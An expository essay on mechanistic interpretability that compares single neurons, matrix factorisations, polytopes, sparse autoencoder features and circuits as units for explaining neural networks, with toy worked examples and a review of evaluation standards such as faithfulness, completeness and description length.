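# Neurons, matrix directions, polytopes, circuits and sparse features: which units best explain a neural network

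## What a network offers to be divided

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs, in enough detail to predict or change what the network does. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three steps: break the network into simpler parts, describe what each part does, and test the descriptions. Nobody designs these parts the way engineers design the parts of an engine. Developers design a training process, which produces the network. How to divide the network is therefore itself a research question, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) counts it among the field's core open problems.

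### Weights and activations

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. The input might be the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and the output a score for each of a thousand labels. In between lie layers, each of which takes a list of numbers (a vector) and computes a new one. A layer consists of neurons. Each neuron multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, the bias, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. The standard textbook function is ReLU, the rectified linear unit, which leaves positive totals alone and replaces negative ones with zero. For an input x, a neuron with weights w and bias b outputs

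ReLU(w · x + b) = max(0, w · x + b),

where the dot product w · x is the sum of the products. With weights (1, −3) and no bias, a neuron outputs 2 for the input (2, 0). For the input (2, 1) the total is −1, and the output is 0.

The weights of all the neurons in a layer, stacked as rows, form a matrix. Without ReLU, a stack of layers could compute only what a single layer can, because multiplying by two matrices in turn has the same effect as multiplying by their product.

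Training adjusts the weights in small steps, and they stay fixed afterward. The activations are the numbers that the layers compute on a particular input, so they change with every input. A researcher can try to divide either the weights or the activations.

To divide the activations, a researcher runs the network on many inputs, records the vector at some layer for each one, and looks for recurring patterns, so the result depends partly on the inputs chosen. The researcher can divide the weights without any inputs, by taking a matrix apart. A part of the activations is something present on a given input, such as the trace of a dog's nose in a photograph, while a part of the weights is a step of computation that turns one pattern into another whenever the first occurs. A full explanation needs both, because a list of activation patterns leaves out what the next layer does with them, and a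 list of weight steps may include some that no realistic input triggers.

### Inside a transformer

Much of the recent work concerns language models, and most of these are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector. Layer after layer then adds something to that vector. The running total is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat it as a communication channel: the stream does no processing of its own, and the layers pass information to one another through it. If h is the stream on entry to a layer, and one leaves out a rescaling step, the layer computes

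h′ = h + Attention(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

The attention block contains several attention heads working in parallel, and their job is to move information between tokens. For each token, a head calculates how much weight to give the tokens it can draw on, takes a mixture of information from them in those proportions, and adds the mixture to the stream. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately. It maps the stream vector to a wider hidden layer, typically four times as wide, applies a nonlinearity to each entry, and maps the result back:

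MLP(h) = W₂ ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂.

Many current models use smoother or gated functions in place of ReLU, but the layout is much the same.

A transformer has two kinds of coordinate that could be called neurons. A hidden neuron is one entry of the MLP's wide layer, after the nonlinearity and before the map back to the residual stream. A stream coordinate is one entry of the residual stream, or of what a block adds to it. ReLU acts on each hidden neuron separately, which gives that set of axes a special role (the field calls it a privileged basis). Nothing in the architecture does the same for the stream. If an engineer rotated every vector that the layers write to the stream and applied the opposite rotation wherever a layer reads from it, the model would behave exactly as before, but every stream coordinate would hold a different number. Any meaning previously found in one coordinate would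 now be spread over many.

In practice, however, some stream coordinates do stand out. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tentatively attribute this to Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the weights in training. The distinction between stream coordinates and hidden neurons still matters when comparing units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier work compared learned features with the MLP's outputs, which are stream coordinates, and not with its hidden neurons.

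### Features and directions

It is also unclear what the parts should capture. Researchers speak of "features", but Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found the word hard to define and considered three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A feature could be any function of the input, but then "cat plus car" would count as much as "cat". It could be any property that people understand, but a network that predicts how proteins fold may have discovered a chemical structure that nobody has named yet. They settled loosely on a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that this definition is slightly circular.

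Other definitions place the feature inside the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) defines features as the units of representation that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature purely geometrically, as a subspace, and leaves its meaning to be established by experiment. These definitions combine two things that a comparison of units has to keep separate. Here, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and a unit is whatever part of the network an explanation uses to account for a feature. This leaves open whether features and units match one to one.

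A common hypothesis is that features correspond to directions. A direction is a weighted combination of coordinates and can be pictured as an arrow in the space of possible activation vectors. If feature 1 has direction f₁ and strength x₁, and likewise for the others, the activation vector is the sum x₁f₁ + x₂f₂ + … In word vectors, for example, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen", as though the space had one direction for gender and another for royalty. The hypothesis also fits how networks compute, because a neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and so can pick out a direction in a single step. A single neuron is a special case, a direction along one axis.

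*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, lists several representations that single directions describe badly. It treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

### Why superposition makes the choice hard

The choice of unit would be easy if each feature had its own neuron. Some neurons do seem to be monosemantic, meaning that they respond to one feature, but many others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) shows a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to dog noses and metal poles, and perhaps to boats. A neuron in GPT-2 Medium, an early language model, responds to commas in lists, certain prepositions, and adjectives such as "small" and "tired".

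The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, along directions that are not at right angles. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Storing features this way causes interference, meaning that when one feature is present, the activation vector also points slightly along the directions of others. Interference stays low if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because sparse features rarely occur together. ReLU also helps because it can set small false readings to zero.

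In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues observed this in small networks trained to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important, on perpendicular axes, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

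The same thing seems likely to happen in a transformer's residual stream. According to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, halfway through a 50-layer model, the preceding MLPs contain about 100 times as many hidden neurons as the stream has dimensions to carry their results.

In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has coordinates, so neither the individual coordinates nor any rotated set of perpendicular axes can match the features one to one. The number of features also can't be inferred from the layer's size, so the researcher or the method has to set how many to look for. When several features are active at once, more than one combination may fit the same activation vector, and choosing between them requires a further assumption, such as that few features are active at a time.

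How far real language models work this way remains unsettled. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in these models is a hypothesis, and they cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and co-workers in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though the network had enough neurons for every feature to have its own. Bereska and Gavves add two more possible causes. Random noise during training might lead a network to spread a feature over several neurons as a safeguard, or the features might lie at right angles to each other without lining up with the neurons. A rotation could separate the features in that last case, but not under superposition. A polysemantic neuron looks the same in both cases, so a researcher who finds one can't tell from it which remedy to try.

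### Five candidates

Black and colleagues put the question in its most general form: "What basic objects should we use to describe the operation of neural networks mechanistically?" The components that engineers named in advance make disappointing answers. Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that attention heads are polysemantic too, that whole layers are too coarse, and that some representations may stretch across several layers. Five other answers have serious support, although the first of them also comes straight from the architecture:

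- Single neurons are the coordinates on which the network's nonlinearity acts one at a time.
- Matrix factorisation yields directions by rewriting a matrix of weights or activations as a product of simpler ones, either through singular value decomposition (SVD), which gives perpendicular directions, or through non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which builds the data by adding parts and never subtracting them.
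- Polytopes are flat-sided regions of activation space within which the same neurons stay on and the network applies one fixed linear map plus a constant.
- Sparse features are directions from a large dictionary that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, learns in such a way that a few entries at a time are enough to rebuild each activation vector.
- A circuit is a small subgraph of units, of any of these kinds, together with the connections through which they produce one behaviour.

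The list of candidate units is still open. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) argues for units that multiply a vector for an item by a vector for its role, and warns that an analysis built on the wrong units is doomed. The candidates are also compatible with one another. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) observes that they describe the same computation at different scales and in different forms, and the nodes of recent circuits are often sparse features. But a researcher with limited time has to start with one candidate, and different candidates can give quite different accounts of the same layer.

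### Three features in two dimensions

A very small network makes the differences visible, because in it the features are known beforehand. Its stream has two dimensions and stores three features, along the directions

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−1/2, 0.87), f₃ = (−1/2, −0.87).

Each arrow has length 1, and the three point 120 degrees apart, so their tips form an equilateral triangle. (0.87 is half the square root of 3, rounded.) Elhage and colleagues identify this arrangement as the best way to superpose three equally important and equally sparse features in two dimensions. The dot product of any two of the directions is −1/2. For f₁ and f₂ it is 1 × (−1/2) + 0 × 0.87, and for f₂ and f₃ it is 1/4 − 3/4.

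The inputs are as simple as possible. Each feature occurs a third of the time, always alone and always at strength 1, so the stream only ever holds one of the three vectors above. A hidden layer of three ReLU neurons reads the stream. The weights of neuron 1 are f₁, those of neuron 2 are f₂ and those of neuron 3 are f₃, and every bias is zero. Each neuron therefore takes the dot product of its own direction with whatever the stream holds, and ReLU then removes any negative result:

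| Feature present | Stream | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | (1, 0) | 1 → 1 | −1/2 → 0 | −1/2 → 0 |
| f₂ | (−1/2, 0.87) | −1/2 → 0 | 1 → 1 | −1/2 → 0 |
| f₃ | (−1/2, −0.87) | −1/2 → 0 | −1/2 → 0 | 1 → 1 |

Each cell shows the dot product before the arrow and the neuron's output after it. Every neuron outputs 1 for its own feature and 0 for the other two. The interference is −1/2 in six of the nine cells. Because it is all negative, ReLU removes it without error as long as only one feature is present at a time.

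## What makes one decomposition a better explanation than another

In the three-feature network, the hidden neurons account exactly for every vector in the stream, but so do the two stream coordinates and any other pair of perpendicular axes. The neurons seem the obvious units because each outputs 1 for one feature and 0 for the other two, but preferring them requires a reason other than fit. Researchers have offered several reasons to prefer a set of units: they reproduce the behaviour, people can understand them, they predict something new, an explanation needs only a few of them, or a second analysis finds them again. Each of these standards is measured differently, and they don't always favour the same units.

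### Why reconstruction settles little

Methods that learn directions from activations usually try to rebuild each activation vector as a weighted sum of those directions. If the directions are the columns of a matrix D, and z lists their strengths on a given input, the rebuilt vector is Dz. For any invertible matrix R,

Dz = (DR⁻¹)(Rz).

The right-hand side gives the same vector using different directions at different strengths. So infinitely many sets of units can reconstruct the vector perfectly.

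A preference for sparse strengths narrows the choice. In the small network, f₁, f₂ and f₃ rebuild each vector with one active direction, while the stream coordinates need one for f₁ and two for each of the others. But the researcher still has to decide how sparse the units should be. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on images of handwritten digits, with settings that all gave the same reconstruction error on test images. A narrow dictionary with many active latents produced small fragments of digits, an intermediate setting produced pen strokes, and a wide dictionary with few active latents produced something close to whole digits from the dataset. Since the errors were equal, they gave no reason to prefer the strokes. Joshi and colleagues make the more general point that nothing so far shows that a sparse basis with low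 reconstruction error is the only one.

Reconstruction error also doesn't account for how the rest of the network uses the vector. A better check is to feed the rebuilt vectors back into the network and measure how much of its performance remains. This reveals small errors that have large effects, but it can't distinguish between decompositions that all rebuild the vector exactly.

### Faithfulness and completeness

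A more demanding test looks at what the network does when only the chosen units are working. Arora and colleagues apply it to subject–verb agreement. After "The parents", a language model should score "are" above "is", and the gap between the two scores, m, measures the behaviour. To see what a circuit does alone, they ablate everything outside it by fixing each of those units at its average activation over a dataset. To see what the network does without the circuit, they ablate the circuit and leave the rest running. Two ratios summarise the results:

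faithfulness = (m of the circuit alone − m with everything ablated) / (m of the full model − m with everything ablated)

completeness = (m with the circuit removed − m with everything ablated) / (m of the full model − m with everything ablated)

In an invented case, the gap is 3.0 in the full model, 0.2 with everything ablated, 2.6 for the circuit alone and 0.5 with the circuit removed. Then

faithfulness = (2.6 − 0.2) / (3.0 − 0.2) = 2.4 / 2.8 = 0.86

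completeness = (0.5 − 0.2) / (3.0 − 0.2) = 0.3 / 2.8 = 0.11.

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better, despite the name. Both measures are necessary because networks can contain backups. If two units can each do a job alone, a circuit containing only one of them is perfectly faithful, but its completeness stays close to 1 because the behaviour continues when the researcher removes the circuit.

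Wang and co-workers define a stricter version of completeness, which requires that knocking out any subset of the circuit's units has about the same effect on the circuit as on the full model (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025, *Evaluating Explanations*). Wang and co-workers also require minimality, which means that every unit in the circuit makes a real difference under at least one such knockout. No circuit is guaranteed to satisfy faithfulness, completeness and minimality together.

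Faithfulness ratios can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, as *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) notes. Above 1, the circuit scores higher than the full model, and below 0 it scores lower than the fully ablated one. A circuit that scores higher than the model has failed to reproduce what the model does. For a similar reason, *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) scores a circuit against the model's answer, whether or not that answer is correct, so a faithful circuit should pick the wrong verb when the model does.

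A score also needs a baseline for comparison. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit scores better than all of its random sets. This test is easy to pass, but a circuit that failed it would explain nothing.

### Writing a description and scoring it

To understand a unit, people usually want a description of it in words. Large models have far too many units for anyone to describe by hand, so Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the work. A language model looks at passages on which a unit was most active and writes a short description of what they share. Then a language model that sees only the description and some fresh text predicts the unit's activation on every token. The score is the correlation between the predictions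 p and the actual activations a, with the sums running over all tokens and bars marking averages:

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²).

A score of 1 means the predictions have a perfect positive linear correlation with the activations, and 0 means the two have no linear correlation. OpenAI released GPT-4's descriptions and scores for every neuron in GPT-2 and called them imperfect.

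Predicting a number for every token is expensive. A cheaper method is detection, where the scorer reads a whole passage and predicts whether the unit is active in it. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), a system built on detection and open-source models cut the cost about 150-fold. In a variant called fuzzing, the scorer reads a passage with some tokens marked and checks whether the description fits the marked tokens.

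A description based only on a unit's strongest activations can miss other inputs that activate it moderately, which is a serious problem because so many units are polysemantic. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore uses up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the activation range. It tests the descriptions on separate articles and includes harder negatives, which are passages where the latent is inactive but another latent with a similar direction is active. A description has to be specific to do well on these passages, so "legal text" would not be enough for a latent that responds only to contract dates.

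In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the text corpus, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the descriptions and the wording of the descriptions. Together, these factors accounted for more of the variation in scores than the design of the sparse autoencoder did. For token-by-token prediction on one small model, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance and the design for under 7%. Average scores looked steady, but the ten best latents on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance. A difference in average score between two kinds of unit may therefore reflect how researchers tested the units more than the units themselves.

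Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found a different weakness in stored fuzzing tests for 500 latents of GPT-2 small. In most positive examples, the software had centered the passage on the token with the strongest activation. A rule that ignores the description and accepts any passage with a marked middle token had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, against 0.838 for the language models used as scorers. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the software's code, but a rule that only counts the marks, and so depends less on the reconstruction, still reached 0.969. There is little sign that the language models used the shortcut, but a score of 0.838 is weak evidence for a description when a rule that ignores it scores higher. On passages cut at random points, which removes the shortcut, one scorer reached a correlation of 0.331 when given the real descriptions and 0.013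 when given shuffled ones. The descriptions therefore do contain information, and the comparison with shuffled ones shows how much.

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) proposes intruder detection, which tests a latent without a written description of it. A judge sees several passages that activate the latent and one that doesn't, and has to find the odd one out. This tests whether the activating passages have something recognisable in common, without also testing how well a language model puts it into words.

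### Three kinds of prediction

All these scores measure only how well an explanation predicts when a unit will be active. An explanation may also predict what happens if someone changes the unit, or how the whole model will behave on inputs unlike those already studied. Success at one of these predictions doesn't guarantee success at the others.

*SAEExplainer* (2026) scores descriptions of latents separately on activation and intervention. A description passes the activation test if the latent is more active on texts that fit the description than on neutral texts. For the intervention test, the researchers steer the model with the target latent and with two random latents, producing three sets of texts. A judge must then identify from the description which set the target latent produced.

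A neuron's label can be accurate even if the neuron has no effect on the behaviour being studied, because the neuron may track a concept that later layers don't use or that they get from elsewhere. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, both as claims about when a neuron activates and as claims that the neuron carries the named concept to the output. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates and little or no causal efficacy.

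To judge explanations on new inputs, Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow a distinction from the philosophy of science. An explanation is accurate if it fits the data its authors had when they devised it, and fruitful if it fits data they had not seen. In the small network, "Neuron 1 outputs 1 when feature 1 is present" is accurate as long as features occur alone, but it is not fruitful, because it fails when they occur together. If features 1 and 2 occur together, the stream holds f₁ + f₂ = (1/2, 0.87), and neurons 1 and 2 output 1/2 each. If all three occur, their directions cancel to (0, 0), and every neuron outputs 0 even though feature 1 is present.

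Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to be hard to vary, meaning difficult to adjust to fit contrary evidence. They worry that explanations from sparse autoencoders are too easy to vary, because a researcher unhappy with the fit can always enlarge the dictionary or allow more latents to be active.

### Economy and repeatability

The number of units is the simplest measure of economy, but it means little without a stated faithfulness target, because the target can determine which model has the simpler circuit. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares circuits in a model with ordinary training and one with adversarial training, on a task that requires identifying which of two named people is the recipient of an action. The two circuits were the same size at 85% faithfulness. Above that level, the ordinary model needed a much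 larger circuit to close the remaining gap, while the adversarially trained model's faithfulness kept rising steeply as its circuit grew.

Counts also treat all units as equally simple. One neuron and one direction that draws on thousands of neurons both count as one. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey propose description length instead, the number of bits it would take to send the activations to someone else. For each token, the sender names the active latents and gives their strengths. With L₀ latents active out of a dictionary of D, and B bits for each strength, the cost per token is at most about

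L₀ × (B + log₂ D).

The sender also has to transmit the dictionary, but only once, so over a large dataset it adds very few bits per token. A sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 with 65 active latents out of 25,000, and 7 bits per strength, needs 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 stream coordinates at the same precision takes 5,376. The comparison is biased somewhat towards the autoencoder, because its reconstruction captures only 93% of the variance. In the three-feature network, the same formula gives 7 + log₂ 3 = 8.6 bits for the feature directions, against 14 for the two stream coordinates.

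A decomposition with fewer active units does not always take fewer bits to describe. Suppose two independent properties are each present half the time. A dictionary with one latent for each property averages 1 active latent and needs 2 bits to record which are on. A second dictionary has three latents, for "only the first", "only the second" and "both". It averages 0.75 active latents, but recording them one by one takes 2.43 bits. Selecting for sparsity alone would favor the second dictionary, even though its extra latent adds no information. If the two properties always occurred together, the "both" latent would be justified, because using it in place of two separate latents would save a bit.

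A short code can be unreadable, as any compressed file is. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore also require independent additivity, which means that people can understand each latent separately and that the meaning of several active latents is the sum of their separate meanings. Otherwise people would have to learn what each combination means, and a dictionary of 25,000 latents has hundreds of millions of pairs alone.

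Another test of a decomposition is whether it is repeatable. Many methods start from random numbers, so a researcher can run them twice, match the units from the two runs by similarity and measure the agreement. If the units change between runs, as later results show they often do, they partly describe the run rather than the network. But repeatability isn't sufficient on its own, because the architecture fixes the neurons and the stream coordinates, so both pass automatically. Even when methods agree, researchers can reach different explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recall a case in which two teams studied the same algorithmic task and gave seemingly valid explanations of the same model, but with inconsistent mechanisms.

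### Units as a hypothesis

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) observe in *Causal Abstraction* that a network's weights and activations are fully visible and account for every output, but do not help anyone understand the network. An explanation replaces them with a simpler causal model whose variables stand for things people can grasp. Choosing units then means hypothesizing that a certain part of the network plays the role of a certain variable, and experiments can refute that hypothesis.

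The main experiment is the interchange intervention. A researcher runs the network on one input, copies the value of the proposed unit, and inserts it into a run on a different input. The researcher then makes the same swap on the corresponding variable in the simpler model to get a predicted output. If the network's output matches the prediction over many swaps, the hypothesis gains support. Networks rarely match every time, so the share of swaps that match gives a graded measure of faithfulness.

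The small network is simple enough to try this by hand. In this example, the simpler model has three switches, one per feature, and the hidden layer's output counts as the network's answer. One hypothesis is that neuron 1 is switch 1. Inserting neuron 1's value from a run with feature 1 into a run with feature 2 changes the neurons' outputs from (0, 1, 0) to (1, 1, 0). This matches the simpler model, in which switch 1 turns on and switch 2 stays on. Another hypothesis is that the first stream coordinate is switch 1. The same swap on that coordinate changes the stream from (−1/2, 0.87) to (1, 0.87). Neuron 1 then outputs 1, as it should, but neuron 2 drops from 1 to 1/4 because it also depends on the first coordinate. This second hypothesis fails even though the stream coordinates rebuilt every activation vector perfectly.

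The test is easy to run on neuron 1 because the neurons are the output here. But it creates a state that no input would produce, because when features 1 and 2 actually occur together, the neurons output (1/2, 1/2, 0). Interventions in large models also risk showing how a network behaves in conditions that never arise.

Earlier versions of the theory required each variable to have its own separate set of neurons, which is unrealistic given superposition. Geiger and colleagues extend the theory to variables spread over overlapping sets of neurons. The researcher translates the activations into new coordinates, such as a rotated set of axes, makes the swap there and translates back, so directions can be tested in the same way as neurons.

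### A common set of measurements

Researchers tend to judge sparse autoencoders by reconstruction, circuits by faithfulness and steering directions by changes in behaviour, even though all three can serve to steer a model. Barez and colleagues propose that every method should report on the same five dimensions:

| Dimension | Example of a measurement |
|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Correlation between the importance a method assigns to a unit and the actual effect of ablating it |
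| Completeness | Share of the behaviour, or of the variance in activations, that the units account for |
| Stability | Agreement between units from runs with different random seeds |
| Causal validity | Loss of the behaviour without the units (necessity), and what remains with them alone (sufficiency) |
| Human interpretability | Gain in people's accuracy at predicting the model once they have the explanation |

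Barez and colleagues use different vocabulary from circuit research. They treat high completeness as good, and their closest ratios to the circuit formulas are sufficiency and necessity, which leave out the fully ablated baseline. In the invented case above, sufficiency is 2.6 / 3.0 = 0.87 and necessity is 1 − 0.5 / 3.0 = 0.83, so leaving out the baseline changes little. But if the fully ablated model scored 1.5, a circuit that also scored 1.5 would have a sufficiency of 0.5 and a faithfulness of 0. The circuit formula is therefore safer whenever an ablated model can still do part of the task.

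The last row of the table sets a higher standard than description scores, since people who read the explanation must get better at something. It is also the hardest standard to meet, because studies with people are slow and expensive. The survey recommends comparing every method with simple baselines, such as random directions and single neurons. By its own account, the thresholds for success are partly arbitrary and results may depend on the task.

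### When the standards disagree

No decomposition is best by every standard. The full network, as its own explanation, has perfect scores for faithfulness (1) and completeness (0), but it doesn't make the network any easier to understand. Adding units to a circuit usually makes it more faithful to the model but harder to understand.

Compact proofs are an attempt to assess an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the method, a researcher turns an explanation into a proof that the model's accuracy is at least a certain value. Running the model on every possible input gives a tight bound but takes an enormous amount of computation. A good explanation allows a much shorter proof with a bound that is nearly as tight, while a wrong or vague one leads to a loose bound or a long proof. Nobody yet knows how to get informative bounds this way for much larger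 models.

Many researchers conclude that the right unit depends on the purpose. A unit that predicts refusals is enough to raise an alarm when a model is about to refuse a request, even if it doesn't cause the refusal. Preventing refusals requires a unit that changes them, preferably without disturbing other behaviour. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet, because only one is magnetised. Similarly, the structure that researchers find in a network depends on what they do to it.

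On this view, some units are still better choices than others, because a unit can fail at its intended purpose. Success on a test set isn't enough either. If changing a unit alters refusals on the tested prompts, Joshi and colleagues accept that the unit affects refusals under those conditions. They don't accept that it is the model's refusal mechanism, or that the effect will carry over to new attempts to bypass the model's safeguards.

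## Individual neurons as units

Researchers don't have to search for the hidden neurons of an MLP, because developers fix their number before training and the model computes their activations every time it runs. Studying them requires no second model or choice of dictionary size, and everyone who studies the same model works with the same neurons. Using neurons also leaves no reconstruction error. Sparse autoencoders only approximate the activations, and Arora and colleagues object that the missing part enters the analysis as an error term that people can't interpret. Neurons are available at every stage of training, while applying learned units throughout takes extra computation.

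The coordinates of a transformer's residual stream have all of these advantages too, but nothing in the transformer's design gives them a particular meaning. The case for hidden neurons therefore also needs a reason why features might line up with them.

### Why features might align with hidden neurons

The argument starts from the fact that ReLU and rotation don't commute. ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the vector by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. So rotating a hidden layer before ReLU and undoing the rotation afterwards changes what the network computes. In the residual stream, the two rotations would cancel. Elhage and colleagues describe the activation function as breaking the symmetry between directions, and they usually reserve the word "neuron" for the axes of a privileged basis.

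This is a reason to expect training to put features on the axes. If two unrelated properties each have their own hidden neuron, each neuron's bias sets a threshold for one property, regardless of the other's strength. If each property is instead represented across both neurons, the strength of one affects whether ReLU cuts off part of the other. As Black and colleagues state it, the privileged-basis hypothesis is only that nonlinearities of this kind encourage functionally independent features to align with individual neurons. Elhage and colleagues treat a privileged basis as only the minimum condition for asking whether a neuron is interpretable.

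In the three-feature network, the two kinds of coordinate give these readings:

| Feature present | Stream coordinate 1 | Stream coordinate 2 | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| f₂ | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| f₃ | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Neither stream coordinate isolates a feature. Coordinate 1 responds to all three, and coordinate 2 responds to features 2 and 3 with opposite signs. With these axes, coordinate 1 is positive only when feature 1 is present, so it may look like a rough detector for that feature. If the stream were rotated by 90 degrees, coordinate 1's values for the three features would be 0, −0.87 and 0.87 instead. If the neurons' weights were rotated too, every dot product would stay the same, and so would every neuron's output.

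In real residual streams, however, some coordinates take extreme values. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage and colleagues measured these with kurtosis, a statistic that is 3 for a bell curve and higher when extreme values are common. If no axis were special, the coordinates of a stream vector should have a kurtosis of about 3. In a model with 200 million parameters it was far higher, but randomly rotating the recorded vectors brought it down to almost exactly 3. They then trained models with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers. These models performed essentially as well as the original without the extreme values in the stream, so the model doesn't need special stream axes to work.

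The suspected cause was Adam, which scales updates separately for each weight. A follow-up, *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, trained a 12-million-parameter model with a simpler algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, and found no privileged basis in its residual stream. A coordinate of the residual stream can therefore stand out as a side effect of training, even if it doesn't represent a feature.

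### What a neuron adds to the stream

Each hidden neuron has two sets of weights. Its incoming weights kᵢ are row i of W₁ and determine what it responds to. Its outgoing weights vᵢ are column i of W₂ and form a fixed vector that the neuron adds to the stream. If cᵢ is its bias, its activation is aᵢ = ReLU(kᵢ · h + cᵢ), and the MLP's output is

MLP(h) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ + b₂.

Only the activations depend on the input. The equation has no error term, so setting neuron i to zero removes exactly aᵢvᵢ from the block's output. The gated MLPs in models such as Llama 3 compute aᵢ with a more complicated formula, but they still multiply each activation by a fixed vector and add the results.

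Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, interpret this sum as a kind of memory, in which a neuron's incoming weights are a key that matches certain patterns in the text and its outgoing vector is a value that makes certain next tokens more likely. They tested the idea on a 16-layer language model with 4,096 hidden neurons per layer. For ten randomly chosen neurons in each layer, they collected the 25 passages from the training text that activated the neuron most. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of them.

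The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. One neuron in the first layer responded to passages ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to passages about television shows. Patterns in the lower layers were mostly about wording, often a shared last word, while those in the upper layers were more often about a topic. The patterns covered 65% to 80% of the passages. But the average neuron had 3.6 patterns, so even this favourable evidence doesn't show that each neuron has one meaning. The evidence also covers only the strongest activations.

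Geva and colleagues interpreted the values by multiplying each outgoing vector by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final vector into token scores. The highest-scoring token for one neuron in layer 15 was "part". Of the 50 passages that activated this neuron most, 92% continued with "part", as in "owing in large part". Most neurons showed no such match. In the upper layers, a neuron's top token matched the continuation of the passage that activated it most up to 3.5% of the time, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. In the lower layers the rate was close to zero, possibly because the outputs of those layers are in a form that later layers have yet to convert into token scores.

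Geva and colleagues also found that a typical passage activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, or roughly 400 to 2,000 of them. In every layer, the top token of the summed output matched no single neuron's top token in at least about 68% of cases. A complete list of the tokens each neuron promotes would therefore not explain most of the layer's predictions, which emerge only when the neurons' contributions are added together. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses the key-value reading, comparing the interpretability of these memories with that of sparse autoencoders.

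### From fly detectors to automated descriptions

The idea of studying networks one neuron at a time comes from neuroscience. According to Black and colleagues, the "neuron doctrine" dominated that field for about a hundred years. It held that understanding a brain meant understanding how individual neurons respond and what roles they play in larger circuits. Researchers following it found cells in the frog's retina that detect small moving patches ("fly detectors"), cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges, and cells higher in the visual system that respond to faces.

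Researchers made similar discoveries in artificial networks. Many neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1 clearly correspond to single features, such as curves, and vision researchers have found others for cars and for dog heads at a particular angle. In networks that process text, according to Barez and colleagues, early studies found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length. Researchers found these neurons largely by hand and reported the striking ones, so their examples show that some neurons have simple descriptions but not how many do.

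In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of a GPT-2 model. More than 1,000 of the descriptions, about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8. *Exploring Llama 3 8B MLP Neurons* reports that 5,203 of them, or 1.7%, scored at least 0.7. OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting.

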